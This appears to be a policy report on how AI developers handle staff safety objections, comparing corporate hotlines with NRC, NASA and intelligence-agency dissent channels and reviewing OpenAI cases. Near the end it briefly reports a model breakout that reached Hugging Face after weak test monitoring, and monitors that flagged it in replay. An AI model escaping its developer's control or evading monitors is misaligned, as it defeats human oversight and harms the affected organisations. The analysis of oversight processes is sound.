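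A Slack thread can also end without a decision. Nobody has to investigate the concern raised there or include it in the quarterly reports that directors receive under SB 53. The engineer might use the hotline only after colleagues have dismissed her objection, and by then an anonymous report would do little to hide her identity.

The number of hotline reports cannot show whether the Slack view is right. These invented figures describe two developers whose staff have the same number of technical concerns in a year.

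| | Staff speak openly | Staff keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Raised on Slack or in meetings | 17 | 5 |
| Sent to the hotline | 1 | 1 |
| Never raised | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

A single report at the open developer is reassuring about the other concerns, but the report itself is alarming because somebody decided that the usual discussion had failed or was unsafe. A report at the quiet developer may be no worse than the 14 concerns that nobody mentioned. The compliance officer should take the report seriously at either company, but only the quiet developer needs to look for other concerns.

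A developer could find out whether its staff voice their doubts by examining tests that later turned out to be flawed. A reviewer from outside the team would ask who had doubted each test at the time and whether they had said so, then check the answers against old messages and meeting notes. If people had objected openly to five out of six flawed tests, the view that staff raise concerns on Slack would look fairly sound. A quiet hotline would be a bad sign if several people had privately doubted each test and nobody had put those doubts in writing.

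## Records from nuclear regulation, spaceflight and intelligence

An objection raised on Slack can be forgotten before anyone decides whether it was right. After serious accidents, the US nuclear regulator and NASA adopted procedures meant to force a decision on staff objections. Intelligence agencies face a different problem: how to let people report concerns that involve secret information. All three resemble AI developers in ways that ordinary corporations do not.

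| Setting | Shared with AI developers | Not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Experts disagree about rare, severe risks | It judges other organisations' plants, does not profit from approving them and publishes much of its reasoning |
| NASA | It builds dangerous technology itself and has launch dates to meet | A fatal mistake usually shows within minutes or days |
| Intelligence agencies | Secrecy between teams and strong loyalty to a mission | The channel is for wrongdoing, and a leak can mean prison |

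None of these bodies pays its staff in equity, so their records say nothing about what shares do to reporting.

### The nuclear regulator's four routes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Its poster *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* lists four ways for staff to disagree: informal discussion, an open-door policy, non-concurrence and the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO).

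Staff are supposed to start by talking to colleagues and their supervisor. If that fails, the open-door policy lets them ask to see any manager, including the commissioners who head the agency.

Non-concurrence is for people who helped to write or review a draft. An engineer who thinks a safety evaluation is wrong can formally decline to sign off on it and put her reasons in writing. She gets at least one meeting and can ask for a written evaluation of her objection. The manager can overrule her and, according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, can sign the document before finishing the evaluation of her objection if there is a "compelling reason".

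The DPO is for positions that the agency has already adopted. The NRC created it in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes how it worked before recent changes:

1. The employee submits a written objection. She explains how she tried to settle the matter informally, or why she did not try.
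2. The program manager sets up a panel of at least three people. Where feasible, they have relevant expertise and come from outside the chain of command of anyone involved. One of them should come from a list that the employee suggests.
3. The panel writes a summary of the issues, and everyone involved signs off on it.
4. The panel reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
5. A senior official, usually an office director or regional administrator, reads the report and issues a written decision.
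6. The employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, a senior career official, whose decision is final.

Contractors can file a DPO but cannot appeal. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can work through a surrogate, who carries questions and answers between her and the panel. The panel can then keep asking questions without learning who is answering them, which solves a problem that hotlines have with anonymous technical reports.

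### How many people object

NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) since 2004. The agency had issued 24 decisions, and one employee had withdrawn a DPO. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed a little over three DPOs and almost 15 non-concurrences a year.

The NRC had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees in those years, so it received about 0.5 formal objections per 100 staff each year. At that rate, an AI developer with 5,000 staff would receive about 25 a year, compared with the one or two technical reports that a hotline might produce under the earlier assumptions. Part of the gap arises because NRC staff routinely sign off on regulatory decisions, which gives them a natural opportunity to object. But staff at an AI developer have such opportunities too, for example when a team signs off on a model's safety tests.

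More recently, the total has been about ten a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). As with hotline reports, the number alone cannot show whether staff are settling more disagreements informally or have become more reluctant to file.

### One opinion, from filing to appeal

In 2018 an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) about the agency's reply to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The reply covered the regulatory path for putting test assemblies of a new, more accident-resistant fuel into reactors. The deciding official rejected the objection, and the employee appealed to the executive director's office.

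The official who decided the appeal answered it in March 2019, and the NRC clarified its policies and processes as a result. He thanked the employee for his "critical thinking, diverse perspectives, and honest feedback" and said the changes would protect public health and safety. *Stifling Dissent* describes the outcome as a clarification, so the employee may not have got everything he wanted.

A hotline probably would not have helped him, because he was disputing what the rules should require rather than reporting a breach, and most hotlines would have closed the case after the first rejection.

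An older case shows the pace better. NRC records list a DPO from October 2008 about the agency's plan to close a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris would clog the pumps that cool a reactor after a pipe breaks. The agency appointed a panel within three weeks, and the appeal papers reached the executive director in July 2009, nine months after the filing.

Panels also explain their conclusions. NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) addresses an employee's objections to an inspection report point by point. He had complained, for example, that the inspection report left out who had found a similar weakness in another department. The panel concluded from the passage that the plant's owner had found it, and called his objection unsubstantiated. Hotline investigators might also call a complaint unsubstantiated, but here the employee could check the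 reasoning and appeal if the panel had misread the inspection report.

A panel can also agree with much of an objection and still leave the decision in place. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* discusses a DPO about a plant that the NRC had allowed to keep running for 21 days with a broken emergency generator. The panel found that NRC staff had not properly documented how they judged the risk that the remaining generator would fail for the same reason. It also criticised the owner's risk calculation for assuming that no other safety equipment would be out of service. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 18 reasons why the employee was right and complained that the NRC had still told him he was wrong.

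That outcome may be less absurd than it sounds, because a decision can be correct even if the people who made it skipped some of the work. The engineer at the AI developer could be right that 40 prompts were too few but wrong that the model is dangerous. A written ruling can separate these two questions, and the answer to the first is useful for the next test regardless of the answer to the second.

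### How often objections change decisions

The NRC does not appear to publish the share of DPOs that changed a decision. Harrison found that the NRC's tracking systems could confirm complaints about delay but had no data relevant to the other concerns people had raised.

The nearest substitute is a survey of the 12 DPO filers who still worked at the agency in 2013, which left out everyone who had quit. Nine responded. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said the panel was knowledgeable and independent, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Seven out of nine is 78%, but with so few respondents the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%.

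Only 32% of staff who had filed non-concurrences said that the agency had fully considered their views before it made a decision, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Seven of the nine DPO filers said their views had been fully considered. The samples are too small and too different for a firm conclusion, but one plausible reason for the gap is that the managers who want the document signed evaluate a non-concurrence, whereas a DPO goes to a panel with a member whom the employee suggested. If that is the reason, an AI developer should not let the people who want to launch a model evaluate an objection to its safety test.

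### Delay and the 2026 changes

Most differing professional opinions (DPOs) between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a recommended 120, but eight of the nine filers in the 2013 survey called the panel's review timely. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that some cases had gone on for years. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes and found that filers worried mostly about whether the processes worked, while the managers who decided cases worried mostly about how much effort the processes took.

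Congress, the White House and outside groups pressed the NRC to speed things up. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended resolving DPOs faster, creating ways to settle them without escalation, and scaling responses to safety significance. The NRC overhauled both processes in March 2026.

| | Before | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
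| Non-concurrence | 59 business days in practice | 11–15 business days |
| DPO | Target of 135 business days, often missed | 11–21 business days |

The NRC tried the new non-concurrence process twice before launching it, and the trials took an average of 7.5 business days. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish it. The agency also saves time by using a tool that ranks each objection by safety significance and by checking whether it has already dealt with the same issue.

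An AI developer would need something close to the new timetable, since a 250-day review could easily outlast the model it concerned. The ranking is harder to copy because staff have to judge an objection's importance before investigating it, and that may be the very point in dispute. A screener who shares the team's view that the model is harmless will rank the complaint about 40 prompts as minor and give it a quick review. Rejecting repeated objections is also risky, because an objection that was wrong about last year's model could be right about a more capable one.

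### Trust and careers at the NRC

An internal NRC study from January 2018, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), compiles two decades of staff surveys. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. The share who thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear rose from 37% in 2002 to 64% in 2015. Neither share changed significantly between 2009 and 2015.

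Staff remained wary of the formal processes. In 2015 about 62% were willing to use them and about 15% were not. Of the unwilling, 82% said they feared negative consequences, or about 12% of all staff. In the survey the NRC reported in 2014, 18% thought that filing a DPO could harm a career and 46% were unsure. It makes sense that so many were unsure, because with three DPOs a year most employees have never met anyone who filed one. An AI developer with a new process would have the same problem, and could tell staff what happened to people who used it, if those people agreed.

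In the non-concurrence survey that Government Executive reported, about three quarters of respondents who had filed objections said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought their managers had passed them over for promotion. The NRC Office of the Inspector General had examined performance reviews in 2010 for its *Audit of NRC’s Non-Concurrence Process*. In several cases, the employee's score fell right after a non-concurrence, but the office could not show that the objection was the reason. The audit judged that the process generally worked as intended.

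*Stifling Dissent* reports that 100% of DPO filers who answered a 2016 survey had suffered negative consequences. This widely quoted figure is much weaker than it looks. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, points out that every answer in the survey was either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent. The admission is more credible because Lochbaum is a critic of the NRC who thinks the agency has a serious problem. But he also says that more than one filer told him privately about giving that answer.

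Formal complaints are rare. The 2018 study found about five reports of reprisal in three years and could not determine their outcomes. It suggested that employees may expect not to be believed or to face further retaliation, and noted that the inspector general can pass a complaint back to the managers it concerns. The agency also had no specific procedure for investigating reprisals against people who raised safety concerns.

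In a worse case in 2012, the inspector general's office referred an NRC engineer, Lawrence Criscione, to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Criscione believed that the agency was ignoring the danger to a reactor if an upstream dam failed, and he had sent members of Congress an unclassified report about it. The office made the referral after his superiors complained. The prosecutor declined the case, and Criscione was still at the agency in 2020. For employees deciding whether to report a concern, one such case could easily outweigh years of reassuring announcements.

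Managers can also face disapproval for filing DPOs. Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the agency's four regions, filed one. He wrote in 2017 that senior executives had called DPOs "nuclear bombs" and had said that managers who file them cause staff to distrust management. If executives at an AI developer talked like this, a good written policy would probably not reassure many engineers.

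### Challenger and Columbia

NASA is closer to an AI developer in one important respect, because it has to decide whether to launch something it has built. It overruled or ignored its engineers before both of its shuttle disasters.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealing the joints of a booster rocket had failed in the cold. The evening before the launch, the forecast was for temperatures near freezing, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which had also produced the worst leak of hot gas past the seals.

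NASA managers challenged the evidence with some justification, since gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. The NASA officials who gave final approval never learned of the dispute. The engineers had noticed the problem, judged it serious and reported it, but the reporting chain failed at the last two steps.

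When Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit to look for damage. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, and they did not pursue the request. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but did not send it to the managers because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and its crew of seven died.

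The Columbia engineers needed images to show that the wing was damaged, but managers wanted evidence of damage before they would get the images. An AI developer can easily create the same problem by asking an engineer to show that a model is dangerous before giving her the computing time for a longer test.

### NASA's formal dissent procedure

After the Columbia accident, NASA separated technical authority from the authority to run a program. Engineers and safety officials now have their own line of command and budget, so the manager responsible for the schedule does not control the people who check the program's work. NASA also added a formal dissent procedure to its rules.

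Under these rules, a person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a higher-level ruling. If she asks for a ruling, she and the decision maker write down the facts they agree on, their positions, and their reasons and recommendations. They present these together to the next level of management. She can appeal up to the head of NASA. Ideally, the project waits for a ruling, but the manager may go ahead at his own risk if he tells the level above.

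Requiring both sides to write a single document together should help with the understanding step. The engineer and her manager would have to agree that the test stopped after 40 prompts, and then each explain why they thought that was or wasn't enough. A senior executive who had never heard of the test could see where they disagreed.

There is little evidence on how often staff use the procedure or what it achieves. Harrison's review, which compared the NRC with NASA and other bodies, found that NASA's only performance measures for it were questions in its safety culture surveys. Individual cases show that senior officials do dissent. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both went on record against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off its fuel tank. The head of NASA overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space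 Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted this reasoning and did not appeal, and Discovery landed safely.

This time the person who made the decision knew about the objections and had to give a reason for rejecting them. The safe landing does not show that the two officials were wrong.

Protection for contractors' staff is a weak point, and the engineers who warned about Challenger worked for a contractor. A 2005 law required NASA to protect its own employees who raise concerns about specific factors that could threaten a mission, even if nobody has broken a rule. Separate laws protect contractors' staff from reprisal. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in 2018 that NASA's guidance on when those protections apply was unclear, so NASA centers might apply them inconsistently. SB 53 does not cover contractors at AI developers.

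### Who has to prove what

Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, later testified that NASA had reversed its usual standard. The engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening they had to show that it was unsafe, and they couldn't.

The choice matters most when the evidence is mixed. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used data from the earlier flights to estimate that the risk of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F was at least 13%. A 13% risk doesn't prove that a launch would fail, but it isn't safe either. Two managers who agreed on every fact could therefore make opposite decisions, because one who required proof of failure would launch, while one who required proof of safety would wait for warmer weather.

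The same applies to one expert's objection in the earlier calculation, which meant a 16% chance of a serious flaw.

Suppose none of the engineer's 40 prompts got past the model's safeguards. She would have no evidence to offer if she had to prove that the model is unsafe, but the team would have only weak evidence if it had to prove that the model is safe. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that 40 independent prompts all fail is (1 − *r*)<sup>40</sup>. This stays above 5% as long as *r* is below about 7%, so the test cannot rule out that one attempt in 15 would work.

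| Clean prompts | Highest success rate the test fails to rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the developer's safety framework required that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, the team would need about 300 clean prompts. The engineer could then win the argument by pointing out that the team had not finished proving its case, even if she had no evidence that the model is dangerous.

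NASA applied the stricter standard in August 2024. Thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule had failed on the way to the space station. Boeing believed the capsule could bring its two astronauts home, but NASA could not predict well enough how the thrusters would behave, and it sent Starliner back empty. The stricter standard delays many things that would have been fine. In this case, the capsule landed without trouble, but the astronauts had to wait until March 2025 for another ride.

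A developer cannot demand proof of safety for everything, because no finite test could provide it. But it can state in advance how much risk it accepts and what evidence would show that the actual risk is below that limit. Without a stated limit, whoever has the authority to launch also decides, case by case, how much proof an objector needs.

### Reporting secrets to an inspector general

Intelligence agency staff work under stricter secrecy than anyone at an AI developer. Someone who takes a classified concern to a journalist can go to prison. Colleagues may not know about one another's projects, and many staff believe that a scandal would help the country's enemies. If secrecy and loyalty stopped people from reporting concerns, we would expect to see that in these agencies.

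The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees and contractors a legal route to Congress. They take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who is cleared to hear it and has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee or contractor can still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for contacting them securely.

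The law defines an urgent concern as a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". That exclusion would not cover every technical dispute, but someone who only thinks her agency has misjudged a risk may have trouble getting her complaint accepted as an urgent concern.

The best-known case, from 2019, shows both the strength and the weakness of the route. An August complaint concerned President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it on within the 14 days. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days, and the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern under the law. Because the inspector general had told Congress that a complaint existed, the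 committees pressed for it and received it in late September. Much of the complaint was secondhand, but the White House's record of the call confirmed its main points about what the president had said.

An AI developer could copy the most useful feature, an independent recipient with the right to see everything and a separate duty to tell the board that a report exists. An executive could still delay a report, but suppressing it would be much harder.

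### Complaints and findings of retaliation

In a 2020 review, GAO found that six intelligence inspectors general had received 5,794 complaints over two years from October 2016. They opened 960 investigations, or about one for every six complaints, and had closed 873 of them by August 2019. Closed cases took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office.

So secrecy and a strong sense of mission do not stop employees from reporting when they have a channel cleared to receive secrets. It is unclear how much they reduce reporting, because the size of much of the workforce is classified, so nobody can calculate a reliable rate per employee. The complaints also include ordinary matters, such as false timesheets, which secrecy and loyalty give people little reason to hide.

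Findings of retaliation are much rarer. In 2018 the Daily Beast described an unpublished official review of 190 retaliation claims at six agencies between 2010 and 2016. The agencies had found for the employee in only one case, which took 742 days. In NAVEX's corporate data, the median company substantiated 16% of retaliation reports. At that rate, about 30 of the 190 claims would have succeeded. Some of the claims were still open and the two sets of cases differ, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

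Secrecy may explain part of it. To prove retaliation, an employee usually has to show that her manager treated her worse than colleagues in a similar position, and she may not be allowed to know what they work on. Her agency can also revoke her security clearance, which ends her career there, and describe the revocation as a security decision. A presidential directive banned this form of retaliation in 2012, and Congress later wrote protections into law.

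The AI equivalent of losing a clearance is losing access to a project. A developer has real security reasons to limit who can see an unreleased model, so a manager who removes an engineer after she complains can cite security as the reason. A rule requiring an outside reviewer to approve any loss of access that occurs within, say, six months of a report would provide some protection.

Staff also need to know what they may disclose. In *Shattering the Silence*, Scher-Zagier (2025) argues that national security secrecy agreements should say explicitly that they do not cover reports of sexual misconduct. He notes that the federal courts exempted all reports of misconduct from their confidentiality rules nearly a decade ago, without bad effects. Court staff handle far less dangerous secrets than staff at intelligence agencies or AI laboratories, but an explicit exemption for reports to a cleared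 recipient would have very little downside for a developer.

### Secret disagreements at the State Department

The State Department has a separate channel for policy disagreements, which the intelligence law leaves out. It set up the Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly to reduce leaks. Diplomats can send a message to the secretary of state's policy staff and generally get a reply within 60 days, though the reply does not have to settle the disagreement.

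*Stifling Dissent* found that diplomats have usually used the State Department's Dissent Channel only five to ten times a year. Many see it as a last resort that marks the user as disloyal or difficult. Former staff said that replies often just restated existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who used the channel to challenge the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, does not recall receiving a formal response. He heard much later that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

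Retaliation has sometimes gone almost unpunished. In 1994 the US ambassador to Ireland retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose her. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation and the secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her job. Groups have been more successful at getting attention. In 2016, 51 diplomats signed a memo on Syria, and the secretary of state met several of them in person. A large group is harder to ignore or punish, but only six people at the AI developer know about the 40 prompts.

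### Dissent processes and hotlines compared

| | Corporate hotline | NRC's DPO | NASA's formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person named? | By choice | Yes, unless she uses a surrogate | Normally, though NASA also has an anonymous option for differing views |
| Who reviews it? | A compliance officer or investigator | A panel with technical expertise | Higher technical and program managers |
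| What do they decide? | Whether the events happened and broke a rule | Whether the agency's position is right | Whether to go ahead |
| Does she get written reasons? | Often only notice that the case is closed | Yes, in a report and a decision | Yes, alongside both sides' positions |

A dissent process suits contested technical concerns better on three of these points, and the loss of anonymity matters less than it seems. An engineer who has already objected in a meeting loses little by signing her name, and doing so lets her explain the problem, answer questions and appeal.

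A colleague who has kept quiet has much more to lose, and so does anyone whose complaint is an accusation. If a manager hid a bad test result, the engineer who reports it should not have to negotiate a joint statement of the facts with him. A developer therefore needs both a hotline and a process for technical disputes, and someone at the hotline who can recognise such disputes and send them to that process. OpenAI's review route for safety concerns already involves experts, but it lacks the independent panel and the right of appeal.

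Written reasons are probably the easiest of the four to adopt. They let the employee spot a misunderstanding, and they leave a record to check if the model later fails. According to Harrison, the US Food and Drug Administration has a good rule for this, which requires an official who decides against a recommendation in a scientific dispute to write a memo explaining why.

### Public bodies and missing comparison groups

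Civil service protections make most NRC and NASA employees hard to fire. AI developers in California can fire most of their researchers at any time for almost any lawful reason, and a researcher who is fired may lose millions of dollars in unvested shares. So even if a process that requires employees to give their names works at the NRC, engineers at an AI developer might be too afraid to use it.

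But the NRC's staff mainly describe harms that civil service rules do little to prevent, such as poor reviews and being passed over for projects. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three DPOs, wrote that the agency then left him out of working groups on subjects where he was its leading expert. AI researchers whom rivals are eager to hire may also feel freer to object than a nuclear specialist with only one regulator to work for.

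Public bodies also face pressure to explain their decisions. Employees can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to publish their differing professional opinions, and outsiders can request the files under freedom of information law. An AI developer could keep all of its review panel's rulings secret, and without outside scrutiny the panel might slowly become a formality.

A more basic weakness is that nobody has compared these processes with an alternative. The NRC may have clarified its fuel policy because of the 2018 DPO, or it might have done so anyway after further discussion. NASA changed its dissent rules, management structure and safety budget at about the same time, so no one can say what the dissent rules achieved. The shuttle's last 22 missions all landed safely, but even if safety had not improved from the earlier rate of two disasters in 113 flights, the chance of that was about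 two in three.

An AI developer could run the comparison that these bodies never did. It would send every serious objection to an independent panel and randomly assign less urgent ones to either a panel or only the usual review by managers. Outside experts would later judge each outcome without knowing which route the objection had taken. If panels changed 40% of decisions and managers 10%, the developer would need about 32 objections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the NRC's old rate of filing, a company with 5,000 staff would receive enough objections in about two and a half years, or somewhat longer after excluding the serious ones.

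## What happened when staff of AI developers raised concerns

No AI developer has published such a comparison, so the evidence from inside the industry consists of individual cases. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects 22 of them. The whistleblower's name is public in six, and insiders spoke anonymously to journalists in the other 16.

### How AIWI chose its cases

In all six named cases, the whistleblowers tried internal channels first and went outside later. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking for answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article by a journalist in Transformer, similarly reports that almost all the whistleblowers he dealt with had tried an official channel without success before they approached the press.

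This pattern does not show how often internal channels fail, because someone whose company fixes the problem has no reason to call a journalist. Suppose staff at each of two developers raise 200 concerns internally, and one developer resolves 180 of them while the other resolves only 20. If staff take a quarter of the unresolved concerns public, the first developer has five public cases and the second has 45. The internal channel failed in every public case at both developers, even though the first resolved 90% of concerns and the second only 10%.

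AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed, and it did not ask the companies to confirm the details. Of the six named cases, only Daniel Kokotajlo's began at a company that mainly develops frontier AI. The other five concern Facebook, Tesla, Microsoft and parts of Google. AIWI found some change at the company in every named case, but people whose warnings changed nothing are less likely to become well known. AIWI credits only two of the six with significantly influencing new laws.

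The 16 anonymous cases are from 30 that AIWI tracked between March 2025 and February 2026, according to its *Anonymous Sources*. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 and xAI for five, which may partly reflect how closely reporters follow those two companies. AIWI concludes that in each case the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. AIWI is a campaigning organisation and relied on news stories, and some of the cases fit its conclusion only loosely. In one, the Pentagon, a customer, pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the engineers were worried about that demand rather than their employer's conduct.

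### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The group formed after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Sayidali and colleagues report that the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

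The letter asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise. It did not allege a particular breach. OpenAI replied that it already had a safety committee and an anonymous hotline, which it had announced that March.

OpenAI did have a channel for raising concerns, but the letter's signatories also had a point, because an anonymous line to a compliance team does not provide an independent expert who can judge a technical argument. Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names. Their anonymity was fairly safe because hundreds of people could have signed a letter about general risks.

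### Warnings about security at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 warning that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign intelligence services. He shared it with colleagues and later with members of the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. According to Digital Trends, a company spokesperson said the memo had nothing to do with the dismissal.

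Aschenbrenner gave a different account in a podcast interview that June. He said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers, which he considered normal practice. He also said the company told him that the memo was why it had fired him instead of warning him. Outsiders cannot check either version.

The memo concerned a disputed judgment, since security measures slow research and no rule specified how much security OpenAI needed. But five people told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns like Aschenbrenner's since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). OpenAI disputes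 the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Spies also target companies with excellent security, so the device does not prove that the critics were right. For judging hotlines, it matters more that these warnings reached people who could understand them and had the authority to act, because a hotline would have delivered the same message to the same people.

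### Warnings about testing

The anonymous case most similar to the engineer's is from April 2025, when insiders told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of major models from months to days. According to AIWI's summary, testers with a six-month window had previously found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

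More automation could make a short test as good as a long one. If a machine can send 300 prompts in an hour, the number of days a test lasted is a poor measure of how thorough it was. But if people needed two months to think of the right questions, faster machines might not make up for a shorter test.

The insiders also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. This part of the complaint is much easier to investigate, because records should show which version the testers used. A compliance officer can start investigating right away when a report separates checkable facts from disputed judgments.

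Two OpenAI employees later emailed top executives with a more specific concern, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, adds that, according to the two employees, OpenAI took no extra security measures. The breakout that reached Hugging Face and other organisations came months after the emails.

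Some evidence suggests that better monitoring would have helped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that when OpenAI replayed the incident with new monitors, the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Their builders already knew what they had to catch, so monitors built before the breach would probably have done worse. Still, the employees had pointed to a real weakness, and the executives' reply addressed only the schedule.

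A formal channel could have made a difference here. An executive can answer an emailed concern in one line without telling anyone else. If the two employees had sent the same text through the channel that SB 53 requires, and their concern had qualified, OpenAI would have had to send them monthly updates and give its directors an account of the report and the response. A director who read "we need to ship on time" might have asked what the monitors covered. House Democrats later complained that OpenAI left out the employees' warnings when it answered a letter from Congress in August 2026.

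### Dismissals with two explanations

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations. OpenAI fired her in January 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that the company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, OpenAI also said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

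Sayidali and colleagues stress that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because a head of product policy objects to things as part of her job, and almost any dismissal would come within weeks of an objection. A count of executives who objected to launches and kept their jobs would help, but OpenAI has not published one. Her colleagues do not have that information either, and some will assume she was dismissed for objecting.

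OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

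The three dispute this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give a separate explanation for each of them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
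- Wang accidentally opened an executive's email because the IT department had not removed an access right that she had asked it to remove. She says she told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking a story about less readable model designs to the press, which they say would have damaged their own work.

The dismissals did not follow a hotline report in either account, so they are poor evidence of how OpenAI treats people who use the hotline. The law probably does not protect the three people dismissed. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who explains that California protects disclosures made to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private third parties, though he withholds judgment on whether OpenAI acted well. AIWI's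 founder, however, treats the firings as evidence of what can go wrong when companies police themselves (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

The effect on other staff may matter more than who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that everyone has to guess what is allowed. They have an interest in saying so, but the uncertainty is plausible. Our engineer might once have asked a friend at METR whether 40 prompts were enough. If she could lose her job for asking, she has to judge the test alone, and she may decide her doubts are not worth reporting.

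The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end such partnerships, but in November it went ahead with assessors from METR and three other organisations.

### Where the reporting chain failed

| Concern at OpenAI | Breach or judgment | Known route | Apparent weak step |
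|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | Judgment | Executives and the board | Action, according to staff |
| Shorter tests | Judgment, plus a checkable claim about versions | Journalists | Unknown |
| Poor monitoring during tests | Judgment | Emails to executives | Action |
| "Adult mode" | Judgment | Objections inside the company | Perhaps none, if leaders listened and disagreed |

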